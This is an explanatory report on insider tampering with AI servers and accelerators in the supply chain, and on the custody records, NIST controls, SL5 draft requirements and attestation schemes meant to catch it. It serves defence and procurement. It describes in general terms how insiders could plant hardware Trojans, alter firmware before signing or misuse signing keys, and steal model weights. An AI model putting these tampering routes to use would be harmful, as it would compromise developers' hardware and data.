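# Insider Tampering in the AI Hardware Supply Chain: Threats, Chain of Custody and the Evidence on What Works

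## How AI servers are built and delivered, and who could alter them

Insider tampering in the AI hardware supply chain is the deliberate, unauthorised alteration of AI equipment, before it reaches the buyer, by people with authorised access to it. The equipment is mostly AI servers, which are computers that hold several accelerators. Accelerators are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Many firms contribute to each server, and the insiders at each firm are the employees, managers, contractors or suppliers' staff whose jobs require them to handle the product or the files that define it.

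Tampering means changing hardware, identity labels or firmware, the low-level software in a device that runs before or beneath the operating system. Diversion is a separate offence, in which someone sends genuine, working equipment to a person other than the declared buyer. The chain of custody records who held an item, when, where and in what condition, from manufacture to installation, and should expose both tampering and diversion.

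MITRE, an American research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) warns that altering hardware can create a backdoor (a hidden way in) that may be difficult to detect and may give the attacker a high degree of control over the system.

### From chip design to installed rack

Engineers design an accelerator by describing its circuits in code, adding blocks licensed from outside suppliers, and converting the result into a layout, the geometric drawing from which a foundry makes the chip. A malicious change to the circuitry at any of these points is a hardware Trojan. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) compares three people who could insert one. The supplier of a licensed block can hide a Trojan in work that the designers do not control. An engineer inside the design house has access to the whole design and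 can put one anywhere in it. Someone at the foundry can alter the chip during manufacture, where natural variation between chips helps to mask the change. The paper is about power converters, but the same three people could tamper with the chips of any firm that licenses blocks and sends its layouts to an outside foundry.

Changes made earlier in the supply chain spread further. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) points out that a tainted licensed block can end up in many products, whereas a foundry's change affects one design. Tampering at the foundry takes little help, however. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (2021), which carried out the attack in real silicon, describes an attack by a single rogue employee with the foundry's own libraries and ordinary design skills. The employee does not understand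 the whole design and only needs to recognise one cryptographic block in it.

A chip is much harder to alter once it has been made. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire circuits on a finished chip, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that AI accelerators are made with processes below 7 nanometres, and their features are too small for most common focused ion beam tools. An insider at the packaging stage, where workers mount the processor with its memory and test the result, would therefore find it easier to swap a chip than to modify one. Few companies do this early work. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, names five key wafer and chip partners in Taiwan: TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, KYEC and UMTC.

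Server makers number the later stages of production. In GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels*, L6 is a barebones system, L10 a complete server, L11 a rack and L12 a cluster of racks, though the exact scope varies by manufacturer. An L10 server can boot into an operating system, according to the reference note *manufacturing level*, so from L10 on a worker can change software settings as well as parts.

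Wiwynn's *Supply Chain Topology* describes one contract manufacturer's production route. Its plants in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia, make boards and chassis. Hubs in Mexico, Czechia and Johor Bahru then add the key components, which suppliers ship directly to them, and test whole racks before delivery to data centres. The boards and the accelerators therefore have separate custody histories until they reach the hub, and a record that begins there would miss both.

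Somewhere along this route, technicians also load firmware and write a secret cryptographic key into each device. The device later uses the key to prove its identity. Every later security check depends on these keys and the hardware that protects them, which together are called the root of trust.

How long a change lasts depends on which part of the server it is in. Erasing a disk does not affect a chip's circuits or the flash memory on a board, and a firmware update replaces code but does not change the hardware.

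| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | Survives a wiped disk? | Survives a firmware update? | Who checks next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Designer's engineers; suppliers of licensed blocks | Any circuit in the chip | Yes | Yes | Designer's verification team |
| Fabrication | Foundry staff who prepare layouts and run the line | Added or weakened circuits | Yes | Yes | Test house, then the designer |
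| Packaging and chip test | Packaging and test staff | Choice of chip or memory; grades and labels | Yes | Yes | Board maker's incoming tests |
| Board assembly | Line workers, component buyers, repair staff | Added, swapped or missing parts; board wiring | Yes | Yes | The same factory's visual and electrical tests |
| Firmware writing and loading | Programmers, signing staff, factory technicians | Code in any part that carries firmware | Yes | Sometimes; an update from a tainted source brings the change back | Signature check at start-up; integrator's version check |
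| Key provisioning | Operators of key-writing equipment; certificate staff | Copied keys; a valid identity in the wrong device | Yes | Usually | Often nobody until the buyer asks the device to prove its identity |
| Server and rack integration | Assembly, test and repair staff; agency workers | Cards, drives, memory, labels, firmware | Yes, except software on the disk | Swapped parts, yes; firmware, sometimes | Integrator's own rack tests |
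| Warehousing | Warehouse staff, stock clerks | Which unit leaves; labels; stock records | Yes | Yes | Shipping clerk; stock count |
| Shipping | Freight and customs staff under contract | Whole units, parts, seals, papers, destination | Yes | Swapped parts, yes; firmware, sometimes | Buyer's receiving staff |
| Installation | Vendor's field engineers, contractors | Parts, firmware, the delivery report | Yes, except software on the disk | Swapped parts, yes; firmware, sometimes | Buyer's acceptance inspection, the checks before use |

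Most of the checks in the last column exist to catch defects. A factory test checks whether the server does what it should, so a Trojan that stays idle during the test won't affect the results. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of altered sensors, has only one real requirement for the attacker, which is that the Trojan must not disrupt normal validation. Under that requirement, it matters little whether a design insider, a foundry or an assembler inserted it.

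### Code beneath the operating system

A server contains many small computers besides the one its owner uses. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists 21 firmware entries for one AI server model, including entries for parts from Broadcom, Intel, Delta and Micron. A rack has more, including the firmware for power-shelf controllers and power supplies covered in NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026).

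Some of these parts matter far more to an AI developer than others. The accelerator runs its own firmware and holds the model in memory while it computes. The network card handles incoming and outgoing traffic. Some servers use a data processing unit instead, which is a more capable card with its own processors. A storage controller sits between the operating system and the drives, so the operating system receives only the data that the controller returns. Boot firmware initialises the hardware and starts the operating system.

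The baseboard management controller (BMC) has the widest reach. It is a small computer on the server's board that administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the machine remotely, even when the main system is off. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the BMC can change boot settings, install firmware and control how the server starts. The draft ranks threats to firmware integrity among the most significant that AI data centres face. Firmware runs with high privileges, stays in place when the owner reinstalls the operating system, and can remain even after the disk is replaced.

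Altered firmware is also hard to detect. Security software normally runs inside the operating system and gets its information about the hardware largely from the firmware, so altered firmware can report false information.

A routine update does not necessarily remove altered firmware either. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, the BMC itself processes the components in an update bundle and skips any whose version already matches. Altered code with the current version number could therefore survive the update, and an altered BMC would be processing the update meant to remove it. Vendors address this with digital signatures and with attestation, a signed report from a device stating its identity and the firmware it has loaded. But the security components that support these checks also run firmware, and they account for four of the 21 entries on NVIDIA's list.

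### Four things an insider could do

Fewer people can alter a chip's circuits than can tamper in other ways, but this kind of tampering is the hardest to undo. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that Trojans in accelerators could corrupt models, plant backdoors or extract information, citing an earlier academic survey rather than an incident. A Trojan inserted during design or fabrication could also bypass any monitor on the same chip, a limitation that *BARE-AI* (2026) acknowledges for its own monitor.

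*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a malicious foundry or block supplier could also alter the arithmetic unit so that it passes the vendor's tests but then ages quickly and makes errors in use. An AI developer might never suspect sabotage, because hardware faults are common. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks, and that many defective chips already pass factory tests and return wrong results without warning.

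Changing firmware costs less, and many more people could do it. Vendors sign their firmware with a private key. Secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage runs only if its signature is valid, should then reject any code altered after signing. An insider can get past this check by altering the code before the vendor signs it, or by misusing the key to sign altered code.

The main target would be the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever copies them has the model. Accelerator, BMC and network firmware are all well placed to steal them, although the copy would still have to leave over some connection, and the buyer can watch its networks. Altering the model's outputs would take a far smaller change. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Toronto in which one flipped bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy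 from 80% to 0.1%. No insider was involved, and so large a drop would be obvious. A developer would worry more about a subtler change that caused wrong answers only on chosen inputs.

Swapping components or labels requires little knowledge of chips. A worker might replace a good memory module with a used one and sell the original, or move a serial number from one unit to another. The developer then pays for equipment that is missing or unreliable. A swap can also introduce a part that someone altered elsewhere, which is why buyers care about provenance, the evidence of where a component came from and who made it. The person responsible need not touch the machine. *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013) describes an attack in which a trusted engineer on the project directs staff to use a compromised component in place of the approved one.

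Falsifying records does not alter the machine, so it is not tampering in itself, but it hides the other acts. For example, someone might write a clean test log for a board that nobody tested, or a serial-number list that matches the wrong boxes. It also usually accompanies diversion, because the loss of genuine equipment can go unnoticed for a long time if the paperwork still places it with the declared buyer.

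### Insiders, hackers, thieves and whole companies

Miller's catalogue, compiled for the US Department of Defense, lists 41 attack patterns and who carries out each one. The attackers range from an outsider who gets malware into a development system by e-mail to packing and shipping staff, firmware programmers and a chip manufacturer deep in the supply chain. Miller drew mainly on existing threat lists and risk guides, so the catalogue shows what could happen but not how often it does.

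An outside hacker has to break in, which may leave traces. An insider can log in with a valid password at the usual hour and do something that resembles normal work. A hacker who steals an insider's password looks much the same, but cannot physically alter the hardware. Limits on what one person can do alone, such as a two-person rule for sensitive actions, directly address the insider threat.

Thieves who take equipment in transit want to sell it. They have a sealed box for a short time, with no signing keys and no access to the vendor's records, and the theft usually shows up as a missing delivery. Interdiction, in which someone intercepts the equipment, alters it and sends it on, is more serious. The result can resemble an insider's work, but the attacker has to open and reclose the packaging without the factory's tools, or with a shipping insider's help.

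When the vendor acts as a whole, whether by its management's choice or under pressure from a government, its internal controls stop working. Both people under a two-person rule have the same instructions. The vendor also supplies the signing keys, the custody records and the reference values (the published measurements against which a buyer compares an attestation). The buyer can rely only on checks that the vendor does not control, and few of those exist for the inside of a modern chip. A senior manager who can order subordinates to ignore tampering falls between this case and the lone insider.

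Vendor insiders also differ from the data centre's own staff, the people Guo and Tomlinson mean when they discuss insider threats. A buyer can vet its own administrators and log what they do, but it cannot do the same for a technician at a supplier's supplier.

### Speed and concentration

Guo and Tomlinson argue in NIST's draft SP 800-239, released in July 2026, that demand for AI hardware has shortened innovation cycles and created a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". They say attackers, including nation-states, target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, steal designs or enable sabotage.

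The draft covers this in a single paragraph, with no audit results or incident counts, and leaves the supply chain and operating personnel to a separate NIST initiative. "Poorly secured" is therefore an official judgement that the draft does not back with measurements. The reasoning is still plausible, because faster product cycles leave less time to vet new staff and suppliers, and a factory under pressure to ship has a reason to approve a doubtful unit.

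NVIDIA (2026) reported in May that partners at more than 350 factories in 30 countries were ramping up production of its Vera Rubin platform. More than a million rack components for the platform, from 25 factory sites, come together in Taiwan. These hundreds of factories employ a great many insiders, most of whom can affect only a small part of the product. The few firms that make and package the chips have fewer insiders, but a change there could reach almost every buyer. This concentration also helps defenders, because a few sites are easier to guard well.

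The large cloud companies design their own servers and usually have contract manufacturers build them, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How it works*. It lists Quanta as a supplier to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and Foxconn as a supplier to Google and Amazon. One dishonest technician at either manufacturer could therefore be in a position to alter servers for competing clouds.

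## What standards and contracts ask vendors and buyers to do

An AI developer cannot supervise its suppliers' staff, but it can choose its suppliers, write security terms into contracts, ask for records and inspect what arrives. Much of the published advice on these steps draws on two NIST documents. Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, each a short requirement with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Its supply chain risk management (SR) family covers suppliers. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) explains how to apply the catalogue to a supply chain. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for AI developers, builds on both and adds requirements for accelerators.

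### A custody record, worked through

Boyens and colleagues call the chain of custody fundamental to provenance, but their two-sentence entry on it does not specify what to record. Elsewhere they suggest logging stock and transport data and the approvals that follow acceptance tests. They add that delivery records may need non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

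A useful record lets someone work out months later who could have opened the package, and when. Each entry therefore has to identify the goods, the people giving and taking them, the time and place, and the condition of the packaging, with space to note anything that does not match. In the invented example below, a server maker sends a data centre four servers, each with eight accelerators.

| Field | Server maker hands pallet to carrier | Carrier hands pallet to buyer |
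|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 2 March, 16:10, server maker's dock | 4 March, 09:35, data centre's dock |
| Signatures | Shipping clerk; driver | Driver; receiving clerk |
| Pallet | No. 118, 561 kg | No. 118, 561 kg |
| Seals | 40217 and 40218 | 40217 and 40266 |
| Server serial numbers | Four, scanned from the cartons | The same four |
| Accelerator serial numbers | 32, copied from the factory's test log | Not visible until unpacking |
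| Condition | Wrap and cartons intact | Wrap re-taped at one corner |
| Exceptions | None | Second seal number differs; pallet held |

One seal number differs, so the receiving clerk signs with the exception noted, photographs the seals and locks the pallet away from the rest of the stock, without having to decide whether it looks suspicious. According to the exception report, the seals last matched at 16:10 on 2 March, the carrier held the pallet for the next 41 hours, and nobody recorded opening it. If the driver says customs officers cut the seal, there should be a customs entry with a name, a time and the new seal number, which the buyer can confirm with the customs office. Without that entry, the buyer has to assume that an unknown person opened the pallet.

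Two of the buyer's staff then unpack the servers together and compare the 32 accelerators with the factory's list. That list has to reach the buyer separately from the pallet, because a packer who swapped a part could also reprint the list in the box.

Tampering can go undetected even when the record shows no exceptions. If the packer swapped an accelerator before sealing the pallet and moved the old label onto the replacement, every field would match. A dishonest clerk could also write "intact" beside a broken seal. The record would still list everyone who handled the pallet, which may deter some people and would give investigators somewhere to start. To confirm that the labeled part is the right one, the buyer needs cryptographic proof of identity from the device itself.

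Cloud services need FedRAMP's authorisation to sell to US government agencies. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* lists the SR controls for these services, and its guidance requires providers to document custody of replacement devices as well as original ones before the devices enter the authorised system. This matters because large AI data centres receive replacements constantly, and a spare card in a small box may get less attention than a sealed pallet.

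### NIST's controls and the insider acts they address

The SR family has 27 controls and enhancements, which are additions to a control. How an organisation fills in the blanks in them greatly affects what it has to do. The inspection control, for example, requires an organisation to inspect components for tampering at random, at set intervals or when something prompts it, but the organisation decides which components and how often. Two firms could both comply while doing very different amounts of inspection.

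**Supplier assessment.** Boyens and colleagues advise buyers to evaluate a supplier before awarding a contract and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Buyers should use the same baseline questions each time so they can compare suppliers with each other and over time. These assessments may reveal a manufacturer with poor access controls, but they are unlikely to reveal one dishonest technician.

**Flow-down to subcontractors.** The buyer requires its prime contractor, the firm it pays directly, to put the same security terms into its subcontracts, and so on down the chain. The buyer has no contract with the firms lower down and can't easily monitor them, so it depends on the firms in between to enforce the terms. Boyens and colleagues advise against placing monitoring tools on suppliers' systems. They recommend agreeing in advance what audit data a supplier will hand over, but an insider who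 can falsify the supplier's records can also falsify that data.

One of the controls marked for flow-down is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. If a supplier applied it to signing firmware or writing keys into devices, it would work much like a two-person rule.

Under developer screening, the buyer's contract requires background checks on the supplier's developers and on subcontractors who can enter the development environment. This addresses the programmer or chip designer who alters a product before it is signed or manufactured, but it does not obviously cover packers or warehouse clerks. The buyer may also see little of the results, since Boyens and colleagues suggest checking the screening by asking for summary data.

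**Tamper protection** makes a change to the hardware harder to carry out or easier to notice. NIST notes reprinted by Thiergart and colleagues suggest self-checking components and customised parts, since substitutes for customised parts are easier to detect. NIST's discussion of purchasing methods, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-05*, recommends that buyers consider tamper-evident packaging, controlled distribution and "blind" buys, which conceal who the customer is. With a blind buy, an insider who wants to sabotage a particular AI developer does not know which units to alter. Concealment would be difficult for an order of several thousand racks, though it could work for spare parts.

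**Inspection.** Boyens and colleagues advise inspecting critical components before first use and periodically afterwards. NIST's notes also list a change in packaging, factory location or seller as a reason to inspect again. Inspection can reveal swapped or added parts, but only if the buyer knows what the correct part looks like.

**Component authenticity.** Buyers should have procedures for keeping out counterfeits, train staff to recognise them, and control parts that go out for repair and come back. The repair rule matters for insider tampering because a repair technician has the machine open and a legitimate reason to replace parts. Boyens and colleagues also recommend buying from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributors. This protects much less against insiders than against counterfeiters, because insiders already work for the authorised firm. Insiders can also alter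 the firmware on a genuine part, which does not make it a counterfeit.

The table lists these controls with the support NIST offers for each. The last column shows which of FedRAMP classes B, C and D include the control. Class D has the most controls.

| Control | Insider act it addresses | Support offered | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier assessment | Any act at a firm with weak controls | Expert judgement, with a warning that the quality of the information matters | C, D |
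| Flow-down | Any act at a subcontractor | Expert judgement that checking lower-tier suppliers helps avoid single points of failure | None |
| Developer screening | Altered designs or firmware | The importance of trustworthy developers | In another control family |
| Tamper protection | Swaps and alterations after the protection is in place | A statement that it is essential in distribution and use | D |
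| Assessment before acceptance | Altered firmware, swapped parts, some hardware Trojans | A list of test methods, without detection rates | None |
| Inspection | Swapped or added parts, opened packaging | A list of warning signs | B, C, D |
| Component authenticity | Counterfeit or relabelled parts | Expert judgement that authorised suppliers help | B, C, D |

None of these entries includes a trial, a detection rate or a case in which the control caught an insider. The advice may still be good, and some of it is hard to test, but a buyer with a limited budget cannot tell from it whether to spend the next dollar on seals, X-rays or background checks. In their entry on testing, Boyens and colleagues warn that checks for counterfeits and component origins may take significant resources. They recommend setting priorities partly by how effective each technique is, but the entry gives no figures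 for effectiveness.

### What the SL5 draft adds for AI accelerators

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, published by the American research institute RAND. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 attack vectors, estimated how feasible each was, and identified five levels for AI developers to aim at. The presentation *Security* describes SL1 as enough to stop amateurs, SL3 as a defence against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as the level for developers that are a priority target for a nation-state. The speaker estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, but no lab's level is public.

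The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include AI labs, chip providers and data centre operators, wants labs to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. It published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could afford to recruit someone at a supplier or get an agent hired there.

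Six of the draft's nine supply chain (SR) entries tell the reader to apply NIST's SP 800-161, sometimes with small additions such as X-ray examination and material analysis during inspections. The other three are specific to accelerators.

The first concerns testing before acceptance. The buyer checks a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host computer cannot read their protected memory, that they produce valid attestations, and that they reject unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to put this right to test in the purchase contract. The tests would catch a security feature that someone had disabled across a whole batch. They would probably miss a Trojan that leaves all three features working, and they would not catch malicious firmware that an insider had signed with the vendor's real key. The draft also leaves the sample size to the buyer. A careful insider would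 change only one or two units, and a small sample would probably miss them.

The other two entries deal with tampering. The accelerator should resist physical attack while it holds unencrypted data, perhaps by erasing that data when it detects an intrusion. Chip providers should also use anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacturing and integration, because a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. The draft does not specify what a foundry should do differently. NIST's accompanying notes suggest disguising the design and building in self-checks, which the designer would have to add before manufacturing starts.

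Thiergart and colleagues also note that current commercial accelerators do not yet meet the draft's requirements and that vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks. Buyers therefore have to negotiate security features before a chip's design is final, years before delivery. Only the largest customers are likely to have enough influence over a chip designer to do this.

#### Vetting and two-person presence

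The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's form for security clearances, and the employer checks it against sources that a private firm can lawfully use. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the employer also interviews the person and their referees. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Obligations also increase with sensitivity. SenL-3 staff report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions that apply after they leave.

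Unlike many measures in the draft, this one applies to people who work for the vendor. Thiergart and colleagues assign sensitivity levels to outside developers and call for screening people with access to hardware development or critical components. Read broadly, that could include assembly workers, but the draft does not explain how a buyer would get a contract manufacturer to interview them.

The two-person presence rule is narrower, applying in "Red Zones", the hardened areas where the AI developer processes protected information. Two authorised people must be present there at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. A vendor's field engineer would need a constant escort, which makes tampering during installation or repair much harder. The rule does not cover the factory, the warehouse or transport. The draft separately requires two people to authorise sensitive commands,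 but that requirement centres on the developer's models and the keys that protect them, so it would not cover the vendor's firmware-signing key either.

The draft does appeal to evidence for one part of this programme. It reprints a NIST note stating that there is "compelling evidence" that workplace problems such as disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. The note cites no study, and it supports monitoring an organisation's own employees, whereas a buyer has no access to the personnel files of a supplier's staff.

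Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can be enough for SL5. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, information sharing with the government or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether employers can lawfully monitor staff closely enough in California and Illinois. Screening foreign staff is a particular problem for hardware, because so much of it comes from plants in Taiwan, Malaysia and Mexico. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to work on hardware, personnel and facility security together, which would at least involve the government.

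### Who has to comply

The SL5 draft is voluntary. SP 800-161 is guidance for US federal agencies, and private organisations may also use it. A vendor has to follow either one only if a contract requires it, so large buyers have most of the power to enforce them.

FedRAMP is stricter, but it places the duty on the cloud provider, not the server maker. Its three classes include 14 of the 27 SR controls and enhancements. Every class includes inspection, but FedRAMP sets no minimum amount. Every class also requires agreements with supply chain firms to give notice of compromises. Only Class D includes a tamper protection programme. No class includes flow-down, the provenance control or assessment before acceptance, so a provider can meet the SR baseline without making its suppliers pass security controls on to their subcontractors. The custody requirement is therefore the most concrete duty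 in the SR family for a company buying AI servers.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, could eventually bind more firms. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover counterfeit parts, tampering by adversaries and insider threats. The insider clause names only the department's own workforce, so a vendor's insiders are covered only indirectly, through the clauses on supply chains and tampering.

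The Secretary must then change the department's procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department must follow the framework. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems, but the Secretary must also weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. The law lists source code, model weights and training data as covered components but not chips or servers, though the list is open-ended. A chip maker that sells only to a contractor would probably face new duties only if the rules required the contractor to pass them down.

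The law sets no deadline for the framework. *CMMC for AI?* (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, January 2026), a commentary by lawyers, described it as still to come. The department owed the defence committees in Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, but the law does not require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may not know how far the work has got. Until the department changes its contracts, section 1513 binds the Secretary and not the vendors.

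A companion provision, section 1512, concerns the department's own security policy for AI. That policy must also address counterfeit parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives 31 August 2026 as the due date for a full report on threats and security measures.

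International advice covers hardware in much less detail. Cyber security agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, issued joint guidance in March 2026. The version from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends treating AI hardware like any other technology, which includes requiring signed drivers and firmware, turning on verified boot, keeping logs and putting management functions on a separate network. The separate network would limit what an altered BMC could reach. The agencies also suggest including security terms, such as a right to audit, in contracts with outside service providers.

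The guidance is not binding. Its case studies concern data leaks, poisoned training data, malicious model files and faulty software libraries, and none involves hardware. Its advice on signed firmware covers only code that a worker alters after it has been signed.

NIST may eventually fill some of the gap. Guo and Tomlinson's draft for AI data centres, which was open for public comment until 25 September 2026, is meant to lay the groundwork for guidelines on the computing environment. A separate initiative is to cover the supply chain and operating personnel, but the draft gives no date for it.

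## How signed firmware, device identity and component certificates work

Digital signatures can prove that a part is genuine and runs the vendor's code, which a custody record cannot do. A vendor signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. The vendor usually signs a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

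### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its H100 accelerator does this, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) pieces the process together from patents, driver code and intercepted messages between the driver and the GPU. The process has five steps.

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses, which nobody can rewrite. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine GPU.
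2. Secure boot begins when the GPU starts. Permanent code in the chip checks the signature on the first security processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate controller checks it too. The security processor then checks the first code for the processor that manages the GPU, and that code checks the rest of the managing processor's firmware.
3. The GPU hashes its firmware and settings. These hashes are the measurements. It mixes some of them with its fused secret to create an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for the new key.
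4. The buyer's checking software, called the verifier, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a report with that number, 64 measurement records and its firmware and driver versions, all signed with the attestation key. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

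In the notation below, A → B means that the private key belonging to A signs B.

```
Device:     Root → Model → Provisioner → Device identity → Attestation key → Report
Reference:  Root → ... → Reference file

Report:          random number n, versions, measurements m1 ... m64
Reference file:  allowed values R1 ... R64
```

The verifier accepts the GPU if every signature is valid, n is the number it sent, and each measurement m1 to m64 matches a value the reference file allows for it. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. The verifier uses its own stored copies of the two roots, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply false ones.

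Secure boot establishes only that NVIDIA signed the firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that signed firmware may still have flaws, or NVIDIA may have revoked it. Attestation also covers the version and current settings, but the verifier chooses the reference file based on the version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw could match its own reference values. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that release, the buyer needs a rule setting a minimum version. Such a rule is easy to write because NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the driver and firmware versions as separate fields in the result.

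A buyer can run the verifier locally or use NVIDIA's remote service, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. The reference values come from NVIDIA in both cases. Intel describes a setup with two independent verifiers, its own and NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU against NVIDIA's values.

The same reference service covers some network cards and switches, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet's main standards body. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the files for network devices can be signed or unsigned. A buyer who uses an unsigned file has to trust the download itself.

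### Caliptra and the owner's own secret

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into processors, accelerators and storage devices. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project and hold the seats on its technical committee, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Its hardware design and firmware are public, so outsiders can read the code that performs the checks.

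The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, uses a similar chain:

```
Vendor → Factory identity → Owner-period identity → First firmware stage → Main firmware
```

Each firmware certificate contains a hash of the code it describes. Permanent code in the chip writes the certificate for the first firmware stage, and that stage writes the one for the main firmware. An altered stage therefore cannot leave out its own hash. The first firmware certificate also records whether someone has unlocked the chip's debugging functions, which give access to its internals.

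Caliptra gives the buyer two protections that do not depend entirely on the vendor. First, if the chip's fuses contain the owner's key, Caliptra will not start firmware unless both the owner and the vendor have signed it. Second, when the chip arrives, the owner can have it burn new random data into its fuses. The chip then derives a new identity, called the owner-period identity, from this data and the factory secret. Someone who copied the factory secret earlier cannot calculate the new identity. There is only room to do this twice, so a second-hand buyer may not be able to.

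### What the designers assume about attackers

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the operator of the machine, such as a cloud company. The assumed attacker controls the host computer and, according to Gu and colleagues, can replace GPU firmware, change settings through the BMC, and intercept or alter traffic between the main processor and the GPU, among other things. NVIDIA does not try to stop the attacker from shutting the machine down or opening the chip's package to read its memory.

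The scheme treats the GPU's security processors as trusted, so it depends on the honesty of the people who design, program and manufacture them. The buyer may also have to trust the maker of the main processor. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on protections in that processor.

CHIPS Alliance assumes an attacker who has the chip and can disturb its power supply or measure its power use to work out secrets. For the most valuable secrets, it assumes the attacker also controls all of the chip's replaceable firmware. It again excludes opening the package, along with integration at the foundry, testing after manufacture and the security of the process that loads the secrets, although it calls the last of these critical. A chip vendor can therefore follow the specification fully and still have a poorly supervised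 provisioning line.

### Comparing the delivered machine with the factory's list

GPU attestation does not cover the drives, memory or most other parts of a server. For these, the factory can issue a platform certificate, a signed list of the components in the machine when it shipped. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026), an industry standard, the certificate also identifies at least one unique root of trust in the machine. This is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own key. Each component's entry can include its manufacturer, model, serial number and network address.

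In its *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023), the US National Security Agency recommends that the buyer's receiving department run an automated check on delivery. The software checks the certificate's signature, then compares the components it lists with those in the machine. The agency also advises buyers to state in the contract that any device that fails the check is defective and goes back to the seller.

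Suppose one of the four servers in the earlier custody example has a platform certificate, and an integrator changes a network card after the server leaves the factory. The integrator records the change in a delta certificate, a signed supplement to the original certificate.

| Component | Factory certificate | Integrator's delta certificate | Delivered machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Key 5F21 | No change | Key 5F21 | Match |
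| Accelerator 5 | A-2207 | No change | A-2207 | Match |
| Network card | N-0141 | Replaced by N-0388 | N-0388 | Match |
| Drive 2 | D-9013 | No change | D-9127 | Mismatch; hold the server |

The buyer asks the integrator about the drive and returns the server if there is no good explanation. The cause may be innocent, such as a technician who replaced a failed drive and forgot the paperwork. The buyer also has to decide whose delta certificates to accept, because anyone who can sign an accepted certificate can make a swap look authorised.

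The comparison depends on an accurate inventory of the machine. Many components report their serial numbers as plain text, which an insider with the right tools could copy onto a substitute. An added chip that does not report itself would be missing from the inventory. A component that proves its identity with its own key is much harder to imitate, so the accelerator's attestation is stronger evidence than its inventory entry.

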